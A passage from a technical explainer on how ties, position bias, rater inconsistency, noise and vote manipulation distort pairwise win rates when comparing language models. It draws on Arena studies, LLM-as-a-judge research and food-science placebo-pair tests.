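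The two studies may also have counted different votes as ties. In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues used, 18.7% of votes were ordinary ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", or 35.7% in total. Tang and colleagues' tie rate of 30% to 40% suggests that they combined the two, while Lee's median of 11.4% suggests that Lee counted only ordinary ties. Two models can both give bad answers without being close in strength, so counting "both are bad" votes as ties would weaken any link between ties and closeness.

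The two studies also defined closeness differently. Lee used the direct votes between two models, while Tang and colleagues used ratings that depend on votes against every opponent. Errors in those ratings would further obscure the link between closeness and ties.

Both findings could be true. It may be that almost any two models tie on easy prompts, while ties on harder prompts depend on how close the models are. Testing this would require a single analysis of the same votes that includes both prompt difficulty and the rating gap. The tie rate also depends on what raters are asked. In HUMAINE, a study of human preferences, it was 65% for trust and safety but 10% for the overall winner.

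A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. If the 800 ties in the earlier example came from simple factual questions, the models could still differ greatly on difficult work. If they came from hard prompts and the raters could judge the answers, they would be much stronger evidence of similar quality.

### "Both are bad" is a different vote

Raters choose an ordinary tie when they see little difference between two answers, and "both are bad" when neither is good enough. Chen and colleagues describe the second choice with a threshold, where a rater rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the quality they require. One answer may still be much better than the other, but the vote doesn't record which.

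Suppose two pairs of models each receive 1,000 votes, and every model wins 400. The remaining 200 votes are ties for the first pair and "both are bad" for the second. Any scoring rule that treats ties and "both are bad" votes alike gives the two pairs the same score. But raters rejected both answers in a fifth of the second pair's votes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use either model.

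The threshold can also change over time. Chen and colleagues' study of unchanged models covered 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers compared each pair only with itself, so changes in which models were on the platform could not produce a trend. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Ordinary ties showed no clear trend, so the share of decisive votes fell by almost as much.

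Over the 7.4 months of data from 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat at about two thirds. The 95% interval allows a change in that share of up to 1.9 points in either direction. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so the evidence for stability applies mainly to 2024.

The evidence suggests that the increase came mainly from the raters, who may have raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws, rather than from harder prompts. The increase was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, and it was 1.30 on easy English prompts. It was 1.90 points a month when they followed the same voters over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. However,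 voters were identified by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. The log also lacks the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions.

This drift can make models look closer than they are. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. If each non-decisive vote counts as half a win, the model's score falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66. If non-decisive votes are dropped instead, its score stays at 66.7%.

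But dropping the votes would hide the rise in dissatisfaction. Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters to pick the better answer in every comparison, with no ties allowed, and to say separately whether each answer is acceptable. They also suggest keeping some unchanged models in the test to measure how raters' standards change. When they used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly drift and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

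## When raters see no difference but must choose

Raters who see no difference and can't vote for a tie still have to pick an answer, perhaps the one on the left or the one they read last. If these picks don't depend on which model wrote which answer, each model gets about half of them.

Suppose indifferent raters cast a share u of the votes, and A's win rate among the other votes is p. A's overall win rate is then

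(1 − u)p + u/2

If indifferent raters split their votes evenly, the result is 50% when every rater is indifferent. If 800 of 1,000 votes come from such raters and model A wins 60% of the other 200, A wins 52% overall.

On average, this is the score A would get if the indifferent raters could call a tie and the tester counted each tie as half a win. But random picks add chance variation that ties don't. In the earlier example with 800 ties and 100 wins for each model, the 95% interval ran from 48.6% to 51.4%. If the 800 undecided raters had picked at random instead, the interval would have run from about 46.9% to 53.1%, more than twice as wide.

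The picks balance only if the raters' habits don't favour one model. Choosing by position favours neither model on average if each appears equally often on each side. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which LLM judges saw pairs of texts in both orders. The judges chose the first text in 11% to 92% of verdicts, depending on the run, and in the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Because each pair appeared in both orders, these items pulled the scores towards 50%. A judge that always chose the first text would produce a score of exactly 50%.

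Other habits, such as favoring answers that appear to cite sources, don't cancel out. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took 200 answers and made a second version of each, adding source labels and similar formatting but no new facts. Although the judges could declare a tie, GPT-5.5 chose the version with source labels 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The plain version almost never won, so two models that differed only in this formatting would not win equally often.

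### Not noticing and not caring

A rater may have no preference because they can't tell two answers apart, or because they see a difference but don't mind which answer they get. The distinction matters to a company that wants to replace one model with a cheaper one. Users who can't tell the answers apart won't notice the change, but those who noticed a difference in the test and didn't care might start to care when they use the model for something else.

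To tell the two apart, the tester has to ask another question. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions used in taste tests: which product people prefer, which one is a named brand, and whether the two are the same or different. Each question has its own biases, so testers can't simply use the answer to one as the answer to another.

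*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) asked people both whether they had a preference and whether they could tell the samples apart. In one version, people tasted three samples, two of them identical, and first reported whether they had a preference. Those who did said what they preferred, and the others tried to tell the samples apart. A second version used four samples, two of each kind. The samples differed only slightly, with 7% or 8% sugar in a fruit drink and full or reduced salt on potato chips. Among the people who reported no preference, some could tell the samples apart and some couldn't.

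An LLM judge can also notice a difference without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues searched the judges' written reasons for words about sources and citations. On one set of questions, these words appeared in 96.5% of GPT-5.5's explanations for ties and 40.1% of Claude's. This suggests that a judge can detect the formatting and still call the answers equal, though the explanations don't prove how the judges reached their verdicts.

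### How people respond to identical products

Food researchers have measured how often people report preferences that can't come from the product. They use a placebo pair, two identical items presented as if they might differ. Anyone who prefers one must be responding to something else, such as the order of tasting, chance variation in the experience, or the question itself, which implies that the samples differ.

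Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of identical samples. When the ballot for a pair of potato chips had one "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. Moving that option to the top, middle or bottom of the list made no significant difference, but adding a second or third way to report no preference significantly raised the share, to as much as 60%.

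In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues had people compare real pairs and placebo pairs (two identical samples) of potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. They used three kinds of question: a direct choice with a "no preference" option, a nine-point liking scale, and a six-point scale that combined liking with intention to buy. On the placebo pairs, most people reported a false preference. The scales produced somewhat fewer false preferences than the direct question, and the six-point scale produced the fewest. Kim and colleagues attributed the six-point scale's result to its having fewer categories, which makes identical samples more likely to get the same score, rather than to a change in how people judged the samples.

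Lam and colleagues also included a placebo test, in which each person compared one pair of different samples and one identical pair. The study assigned the tests to 100 people, and a later poster reports results for 90. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any type of test. This is consistent with the other studies, though the figure isn't specific to the identical pair.

Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people six pairs of grapefruit juices. In three of the pairs, both juices were the same. On those pairs, Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and Japanese people 9%. The researchers found no clear tendency to favour the first juice or the one with the higher code number, so a test can produce many false preferences without an obvious bias towards one side.

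Testers can also use placebo pairs to screen participants. In *Paired Preference Tests*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe removing people who state a preference even when the samples are identical, but note that this greatly reduces the number of participants. In food tests, often only about 20–35% remain.

Removing raters who have no real preference can give a clearer result, even though it shrinks the sample. In *The power of three*, the market researcher Kalt gives an invented example with 200 people. Real preferences guide 70% of them, and this group favours the first product 60 to 40. The other 30% choose by position or would pick a favourite between identical samples, and their votes split evenly, so the overall result is 57 to 43. Removing that 30% leaves 140 people and a result of 60 to 40. Kalt warns that the smaller sample reduces power somewhat, but here the distance from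 an even result rises from about 2.0 standard errors to about 2.4.

The example assumes that the screen removes only arbitrary votes. But someone who reports a preference between two identical chips may still have a real preference between a salty chip and a bland one.

### The identicality norm

The responses to a placebo pair can also serve as a baseline. Food researchers use the term "identicality norm" for the share of people who report a preference between identical items. If that share is 70%, a tester should expect about 70% of votes to be decisive even when nobody has a real preference. So a high share of decisive votes doesn't by itself show that people care which product they get.

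Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, examined tests that compare a real pair with this baseline. Such a comparison can reveal something that the win rate misses. Suppose 200 people judge a placebo pair and another 200 judge two different products:

| Pair | Prefer first | No preference | Prefer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical products | 70 | 60 | 70 |
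| Different products | 95 | 10 | 95 |

Both pairs have a 50% win rate, but only 5% of people have no preference between the different products, compared with 30% for the identical ones. A chi-squared test checks whether chance could easily explain this difference. If both groups responded in the same way, each row should have about 82.5, 35 and 82.5 votes. The test squares the gap between the actual and expected count in each of the six cells, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total is about 43, far above the 5% threshold of 5.99. Many people apparently have a preference between the different products, and they divide evenly over which one is better. Christensen and colleagues note that identicality norms can be evidence of this kind of split even when each person votes only once.

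The norm is an estimate, but an earlier test by Daniel and John Ennis treats it as exact. Christensen and colleagues showed that this test produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. Suppose the true share of "no preference" answers is 30% for both pairs, and a tester estimates the norm from 100 people, then tests 1,000 people on the real pair. The norm could easily be off by 9 percentage points, but any gap of more than about 3 points would count as significant in a test that ignores this error. The test would give a false positive about 55% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Christensen and colleagues compared five alternatives and found two that work well with typical sample sizes.

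The norm also has to come from similar people using the same ballot. When Japanese raters compared identical juices, 9% reported no preference. The same result from American raters would suggest real preferences, because it is well below Hasegawa and colleagues' American norm.

### How undecided raters would vote if forced

One way to handle undecided votes is to split them equally, since an indifferent rater may pick at random. Odesky argued instead, in *Handling the Neutral Vote in Paired Comparison Product Testing* (1967), that people who say "no preference" would divide in the same proportions as everyone else if they had to choose. Angulo and O'Mahony challenged this in *The paired preference test and the "No Preference" option: Was Odesky correct?* (2005).

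Suppose 420 people prefer A, 280 prefer B and 300 have no preference. If the 300 had to choose, under Odesky's assumption they would split in the same ratio, 180 to 120. A would then win 60% of the votes, the same share as if the tester dropped the 300. If they split equally, A would win 57%, the same share as if the tester counted each of them as half a win for A.

When the people with a preference split evenly, both assumptions give 50%, but the actual result may differ because the undecided people may lean toward one model. If 350 people prefer A, 350 prefer B and the other 300 would pick B 60% of the time, A's win rate in a forced choice is 47%. A test with a tie button can therefore show an even split when a forced-choice test of the same two models would not.

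Castura (2018), in *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, describes how a standard for advertising claims has handled this problem. Under the 1998 guide, interviewers were supposed to ask a forced-choice question but accept "no preference" from people who volunteered it. The 2016 guide put the option on the ballot. Under both versions, the analyst redistributes the "no preference" answers in order to use a two-outcome test, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about how those people would have voted.

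Evidence from LLM judges suggests that no single assumption about how raters choose fits every case. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models each compare 1,240 pairs of matched résumés. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the candidate they saw first. Forced comparisons with candidates whose résumés had Anglo markers produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. The gap disappeared when the models could tie.

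The paper treats this gap as an artefact of the forced choice, which is a good reason not to call it a strong preference. But an employer with one vacancy also has to choose, so a weak tendency that doesn't show up when ties are allowed could still affect who gets the job.

Ties can also hide useful information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 first scored answers separately on a scale from 0 to 100, using so few distinct scores that about two thirds of pairs tied. It then compared answers side by side. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but a reference standard favoured one answer, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Splitting these ties equally would have made the better answers look weaker than they were, because the separate scores were too coarse to show differences that GPT-5 could often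 detect side by side.

### Greetings on Arena

People also pick winners between AI answers that barely differ. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were greetings such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of these cases, even though the replies were often almost the same.

People chose a winner in 79% of votes on greetings, slightly more than the 72.5% across the whole dataset. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that easy prompts produce more ties, because their easy prompts included simple factual questions. A greeting has no correct answer, so it leaves more room for taste.

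Jung and colleagues suggest that the choices were arbitrary. Some probably were, and people may also have voted just to see the models' names. But the two replies were not identical, as they would be in a placebo test. Someone who types only "hi there" may be checking a model's tone and may prefer a warm reply to a stiff one. If the votes were arbitrary, each model should win about half of its decisive greeting votes, but if tone mattered, a model with a more appealing tone should win more. The 79% figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, greetings made up less than 1% of the data, so they can't have had much effect on overall win rates.

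In a true placebo test of LLM judges, Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash identical answers in 1,600 comparisons, and every verdict was a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reported that LLM judges at the time also declared ties on identical answers. Unlike people comparing two chips, a judge can check word for word that two texts are identical, so the result doesn't show how a judge behaves when answers are different but equally good.

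A more useful placebo for AI models is a pair of separate answers from the same model. In the MT-Bench paper, GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each question, and AI judges saw them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time. For Claude-v1, the figures were 23.8% and 75%. These models are old, but the design is still useful because one answer can be better than the other on a given question, while neither side is better on average. The share of decisive votes on such pairs could serve as a baseline for comparisons between two different models.

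### Differences that raters miss

Raters can also split evenly because they overlook a difference that matters. Jung and colleagues used two LLMs to check the responses in 2,143 Arena comparisons on maths problems with definite answers. In 23% of these comparisons, one response was right and the other wrong. Users chose the right one 74% of the time, and in the other 26% they voted for the wrong one or declined to pick a winner. Users had particular trouble with complex formulas and with calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

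When both answers were correct, users still named a winner 56% of the time. These votes weren't necessarily arbitrary, because the answers often differed in style. Of the winning answers, 50% were concise and 48% gave extra explanation. A model can therefore win votes for its style on problems both models solve and lose some credit for problems only it solves.

An LLM judge may also overlook a difference because of its instructions. Zhao and colleagues created 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion, but left out a supporting step from one answer in each pair. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. When simply asked to choose the better answer, GPT-5.5 always chose the complete one. When told to declare a tie if the final answers were equally correct, it chose the complete answer 2% of the time and declared a tie the other 98%. If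 ties count as half a win, a model that always gave the complete answer would score only 51% under those instructions.

The strictest instructions were a stress test, but milder ones also led to ties. When judges were told to put correctness first and use completeness only to break ties, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie the rest of the time. Instructions that stop a judge from rewarding superficial formatting can also hide real differences in quality.

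### The dispute over human parity in translation

Machine translation provides a well-known example of missed differences. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had matched human translators. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of individual sentences without seeing the rest of the article. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations.

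Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). Professional translators compared the human and machine versions side by side, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents, and could declare a tie. They judged adequacy, meaning how well a translation conveyed the original, and fluency, meaning how natural the English was.

| Question | Text shown | Decisive votes for the human version |
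|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 99 of 143 (69%) |

On adequacy, the sentence test was close to even, and its 95% interval included 50%. When the translators saw whole documents, they preferred the human version. Some errors are visible only in context, such as a name that changes from one sentence to the next or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, so even a careful rater can't catch them from a single sentence.

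Professionals produced the near-even adequacy result, so it didn't come from a lack of expertise. But expertise still seems to matter. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had professional translators and non-experts judge the translations in context. The professionals saw a wider gap between the human and machine versions and agreed with each other more often.

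Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese source text was itself translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier for a machine to translate. When they used only text originally written in Chinese, raters preferred the human translations.

These studies show how much a finding of parity depends on the raters, the material and the amount of context. The systems were from 2018, so the results can't be used to compare current systems with human translators.

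### Expert and lay readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that experts and ordinary readers can also judge creative writing differently. They had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and writers with graduate training in creative writing produce short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

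When the AI models worked from prompts, the experts strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages on both measures, and lay readers also shifted toward them. The experts were therefore not simply more hostile to AI writing than lay readers were.

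In translation or maths, an expert may notice an error that lay raters miss but would care about if someone pointed it out. In fiction, lay raters may notice the same features as an expert but value them differently. To find out which applies, the tester could point out the difference and ask the lay raters to vote again. If their preference changes, they had probably missed something that mattered to them. If it doesn't, the experts' preference may be a poor guide to what lay raters want.

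## When votes are unreliable

Noisy votes move the win rate towards 50% if they favor each model equally often, and the more of them there are, the further they move it.

Suppose a share ε of the votes is random, with each model equally likely to get them, and model A wins a share p of the rest. A's observed win rate is

(1 − ε)p + ε/2

If a fraction ε of the votes are random and A's margin among careful votes is δ, the observed margin is (1 − ε)δ. This is the same formula as for indifferent raters in the previous section, but here the random votes replace real preferences. If A would win 60% of careful votes and 30% of the votes are random, A wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 = 57%. The number of votes needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of the margin, so detecting A's lead takes 1/0.7², or about two, times as many votes as it would if every vote were careful.

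| Random votes | Observed rate when the true rate is 60% | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | about 260 |
| 10% | 59% | about 320 |
| 30% | 57% | about 540 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,050 |
| 90% | 51% | about 26,000 |

Random votes would have to make up 90% of the total to bring a 60% win rate down to 51%, and about 97% to bring an 80% win rate down that far. Because random votes favor neither model, they also can't put the weaker one ahead, except by chance in a small sample. With 30% random votes, however, a true win rate of 52% becomes 51.4%, and detecting the gap takes about 13,400 votes instead of 6,600. Random voting can therefore hide a small gap, but it rarely explains an even result by itself.

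### Errors that favour one model

Far fewer errors can produce an even result if most of them go against the model people prefer. Suppose people prefer A in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. An LLM judge wrongly picks B in 150 of those, and wrongly picks A in 50 of the 400 in which people prefer B. A finishes with 600 − 150 + 50 = 500 wins, although only 200 verdicts were wrong. If every error had gone against A, 100 would have been enough. If instead 90% of votes were random, about 450 would be wrong and A would still be slightly ahead.

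*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula. Let qA be the chance that the judge votes for A when people prefer A, and qB the chance that it votes for B when people prefer B. The observed rate is

p × qA + (1 − p)(1 − qB)

In the example, qA is 0.75 and qB is 0.875. Random voting is the special case where both equal 1 − ε/2. When qA and qB differ, the judge can make unequal models look even or equal models look different, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't correct this.

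This happens in practice. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini consistently overstated Claude 4 Opus's win rate compared with human labels. A tester can correct for such errors by collecting human votes on a sample of the comparisons, estimating qA and qB, and solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + qB − 1)/(qA + qB − 1)

For the example, this gives 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. But dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any error in the estimates, and in the study this correction gave intervals too wide to be useful. Three other methods did better, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. An interval that wide around an even result would still run from about 36% to 64%.

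### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When each model appears first equally often, this bias affects the score in the same way as random voting, even though the judge may give the same verdict every time. If a judge automatically picks the first answer in a share b of comparisons and judges the rest on their merits, the random-vote formula applies with b in place of ε. When b is 1, the score is exactly 50%.

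Judging each pair in both orders reveals unreliable votes. Suppose a test has 500 prompts, and a model wins a prompt only if the judge chooses it in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer contradicts itself on every prompt, so all 500 are ties. A judge that picks at random chooses the same model twice on about half the prompts, so each model wins about 125 and about 250 are ties. Both judges score the models as even, so the tester should report how many ties came from contradictory verdicts.

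*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Noise alone can't explain the last figure. If order had no effect, the least consistent judge possible would choose at random between A, B and a tie, and its verdicts would be inconsistent on only about 67% of pairs.

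Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, and turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. They measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, so a tester who checked only repeatability would have rated it very highly. A bias of 0.192 would result if Qwen chose by position in 38% of comparisons and always favored the same position. In that case, it would turn a 60% win rate into about 56%.

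A verdict that changes when the two responses swap places may be ordinary noise rather than position bias. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. To find out how much of this is position bias, evaluators need to repeat some comparisons in the same order.

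### What changes when an LLM judge repeats a test

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when the prompts and answers stay the same. The test used 500 coding and maths prompts from Arena-Hard, each with one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. Yorke chose this pair of models because its published score was close to 50%.

GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, giving one of five verdicts that ranged from a strong preference for one model to a strong preference for the other. Yorke scored the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss, and zero as a tie. The overall score is the mean of these averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are even.

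There were eight instruction setups, which combined three choices:

- The judge used Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first.
- It reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict.
- It received no description of the task or a statement that the prompt was a coding task.

In October 2026, Yorke ran every setup twice on the same day, and the default setup a third time, using a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

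The setups' average scores ranged from 49.4 to 53.9. The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average, two of these runs gave different outcomes on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, moving towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 and towards o3-mini on 49. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

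Two runs of the same setup contain the same amount of noise on average, so changes in one direction should roughly cancel changes in the other. A stable score can therefore still be inaccurate. If random votes reduce a 60% win rate to 57%, rerunning the same setup will also give about 57%.

Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. Changes were most common where the judge had little or no preference. An unchanged rerun gave a different outcome on 43.4% of the prompts with an average of zero, but on only about 5% of those with the strongest preferences.

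Test-retest disagreement gives a rough estimate of how many votes are random. If each vote has a chance ε of being random, both votes on a pair reflect the judge's preference with probability (1 − ε)². Otherwise, the two votes differ half the time. The disagreement is therefore

d = (1 − (1 − ε)²)/2

If all of Yorke's 21.2% had been full reversals, ε would be about 0.24, and a 60% win rate would appear as 57.6%. If the randomness instead fell on the same close comparisons every time, ε would be 2d, or about 0.42, and a 60% win rate on the other comparisons would appear as 55.8% overall. Both calculations overstate the effect because there were so few full reversals, and even noise on this scale wouldn't make a clear winner look tied.

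Yorke also compared the default setup with other instructions and other judges:

| Change to the default setup | Size of score change, in points | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 to 1.2 | 21.2% |
| Add the coding description | 0.47 | 23.3% |
| Put accuracy first | 0.49 | 26.9% |
| Give only the verdict | 4.09 | 41.6% |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.18 | 38.3% |
| Use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 3.97 | 35.0% |

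Asking for only the verdict lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score, mostly by raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. These instructions also dropped other steps, such as checking the answers for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. The four setups that asked for only the verdict were the most repeatable, with 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changing on a rerun. But a judge that called everything a tie would be perfectly repeatable and would always give a score of 50, so repeatability doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

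The Gemini result is the clearest example of the total staying stable while individual verdicts change. The score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, 19.0 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 was rerun with no changes. The two judges agreed that the models were nearly even but often disagreed about where each was better. Yorke ran the Gemini and Claude comparisons separately in May 2026, with some different settings, so the choice of judge may not account for the whole difference.

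A wrong verdict can matter even when it barely changes the overall result. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge chose the failing program in May and reversed its verdict in August.

The 21.2% figure may not be typical, because Yorke deliberately chose a close pair. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Many of those comparisons set newer models against old versions of GPT-4, so probably fewer of them were close. Ayyagari suspects that the remaining variation comes from how cloud services process many requests together, but did not test this.

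Totals can also change from run to run. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. But with two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

Judges vary more when the temperature is above zero. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench conversations. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two judges each compare answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a few questions accounted for much of the variation. On average, a majority vote over 11 repeats was enough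 to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

Running the same judge repeatedly reduces the noise in its votes but not the effect of choosing that judge or its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) scored 4,676 Arena comparisons with three judges and five versions of the instructions, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one version contained the average of all 15 combinations. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average only 78% of the time. More data narrowed the interval around that one combination's result, which could differ from the average.

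### How consistently people vote

Researchers have much less data on whether people vote the same way twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but only one used stored information about the person. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

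| First choice | Chose the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%. This interval assumes the comparisons are independent, even though the same ten people made all of them. The result for slight preferences is compatible with random choice. The researchers also chose answer pairs that differed substantially, so people might be even less consistent when two models give similar answers.

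If all 24 changes were full reversals, the test-retest disagreement was 32%, and the earlier formula gives ε = 0.4. A 60% win rate would then appear as 56%. If the same comparisons were coin tosses both times, ε would be 0.64, and a 60% win rate on the others would appear as 53.6% overall. Both distortions are large, but neither would reduce a 60% win rate to 50%. Some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other model, which would make both values of ε too high.

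Asking more people to repeat their choices over several sessions would give a better estimate. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used this design to ask people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 scenarios per session in up to ten sessions. Six of the scenarios were repeated, three chosen to be controversial and three uncontroversial. A similar test of AI answers could show whether people change their minds mainly on close pairs, as Yorke's judge did.

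Asking people to confirm their votes may not catch mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences, and the annotators did not notice.

### Careless and manipulated votes

Public platforms have little control over how carefully people vote. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a public test that ran for four days at a conference and online. The organisers counted 1,291 of 1,685 votes. They left out votes cast too quickly for someone to have read both answers, all votes from browsers whose votes mostly failed this check, and their own votes.

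The organisers also included comparisons where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Someone clicking at random would fail at least half the time, so few of the voters who saw the checks were choosing completely at random. But an off-topic answer is easy to spot, so passing doesn't show that a voter would carefully compare two good answers.

Even a small share of careless votes can affect a crowded leaderboard. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found in a simulation that 10% careless votes could move two of three models by five places. Random votes spread evenly across all models would shrink the gaps between them without changing their underlying order, but chance can reverse smaller gaps more easily. Careless votes are hard to remove because they often look the same as votes from careful people who couldn't easily tell the answers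 apart.

Deliberate manipulation is more damaging than random voting because all the false votes can favour one model. Suppose A leads B by 550 votes to 450. Adding 100 random votes would leave A with about 54.5%, while adding 100 dishonest votes for B would bring A down to 50%.

An attacker can also manipulate a leaderboard with few votes relative to its total. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million historical votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that altering a simulated leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes. Hiding the models' names offers only limited protection, because the same paper showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95% accuracy.

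Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and its developers worked with these researchers to add more defences. The researchers estimate that the defences make attacks substantially more expensive. Arena has also collected millions more votes since the 2025 simulation. But a new model starts with few votes, so a small number of false votes could still move its rating.

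## When each model is better at different things

Noise pulls a win rate towards 50% but rarely brings a clear lead all the way down to it. Opposite strengths can do that easily, but whether they cancel depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model A wins 70% of the comparisons on coding prompts and 30% of those on writing prompts. An equal mix gives A an overall win rate of 50%. With 70% coding prompts and 30% writing prompts, the same models and the same raters give

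0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

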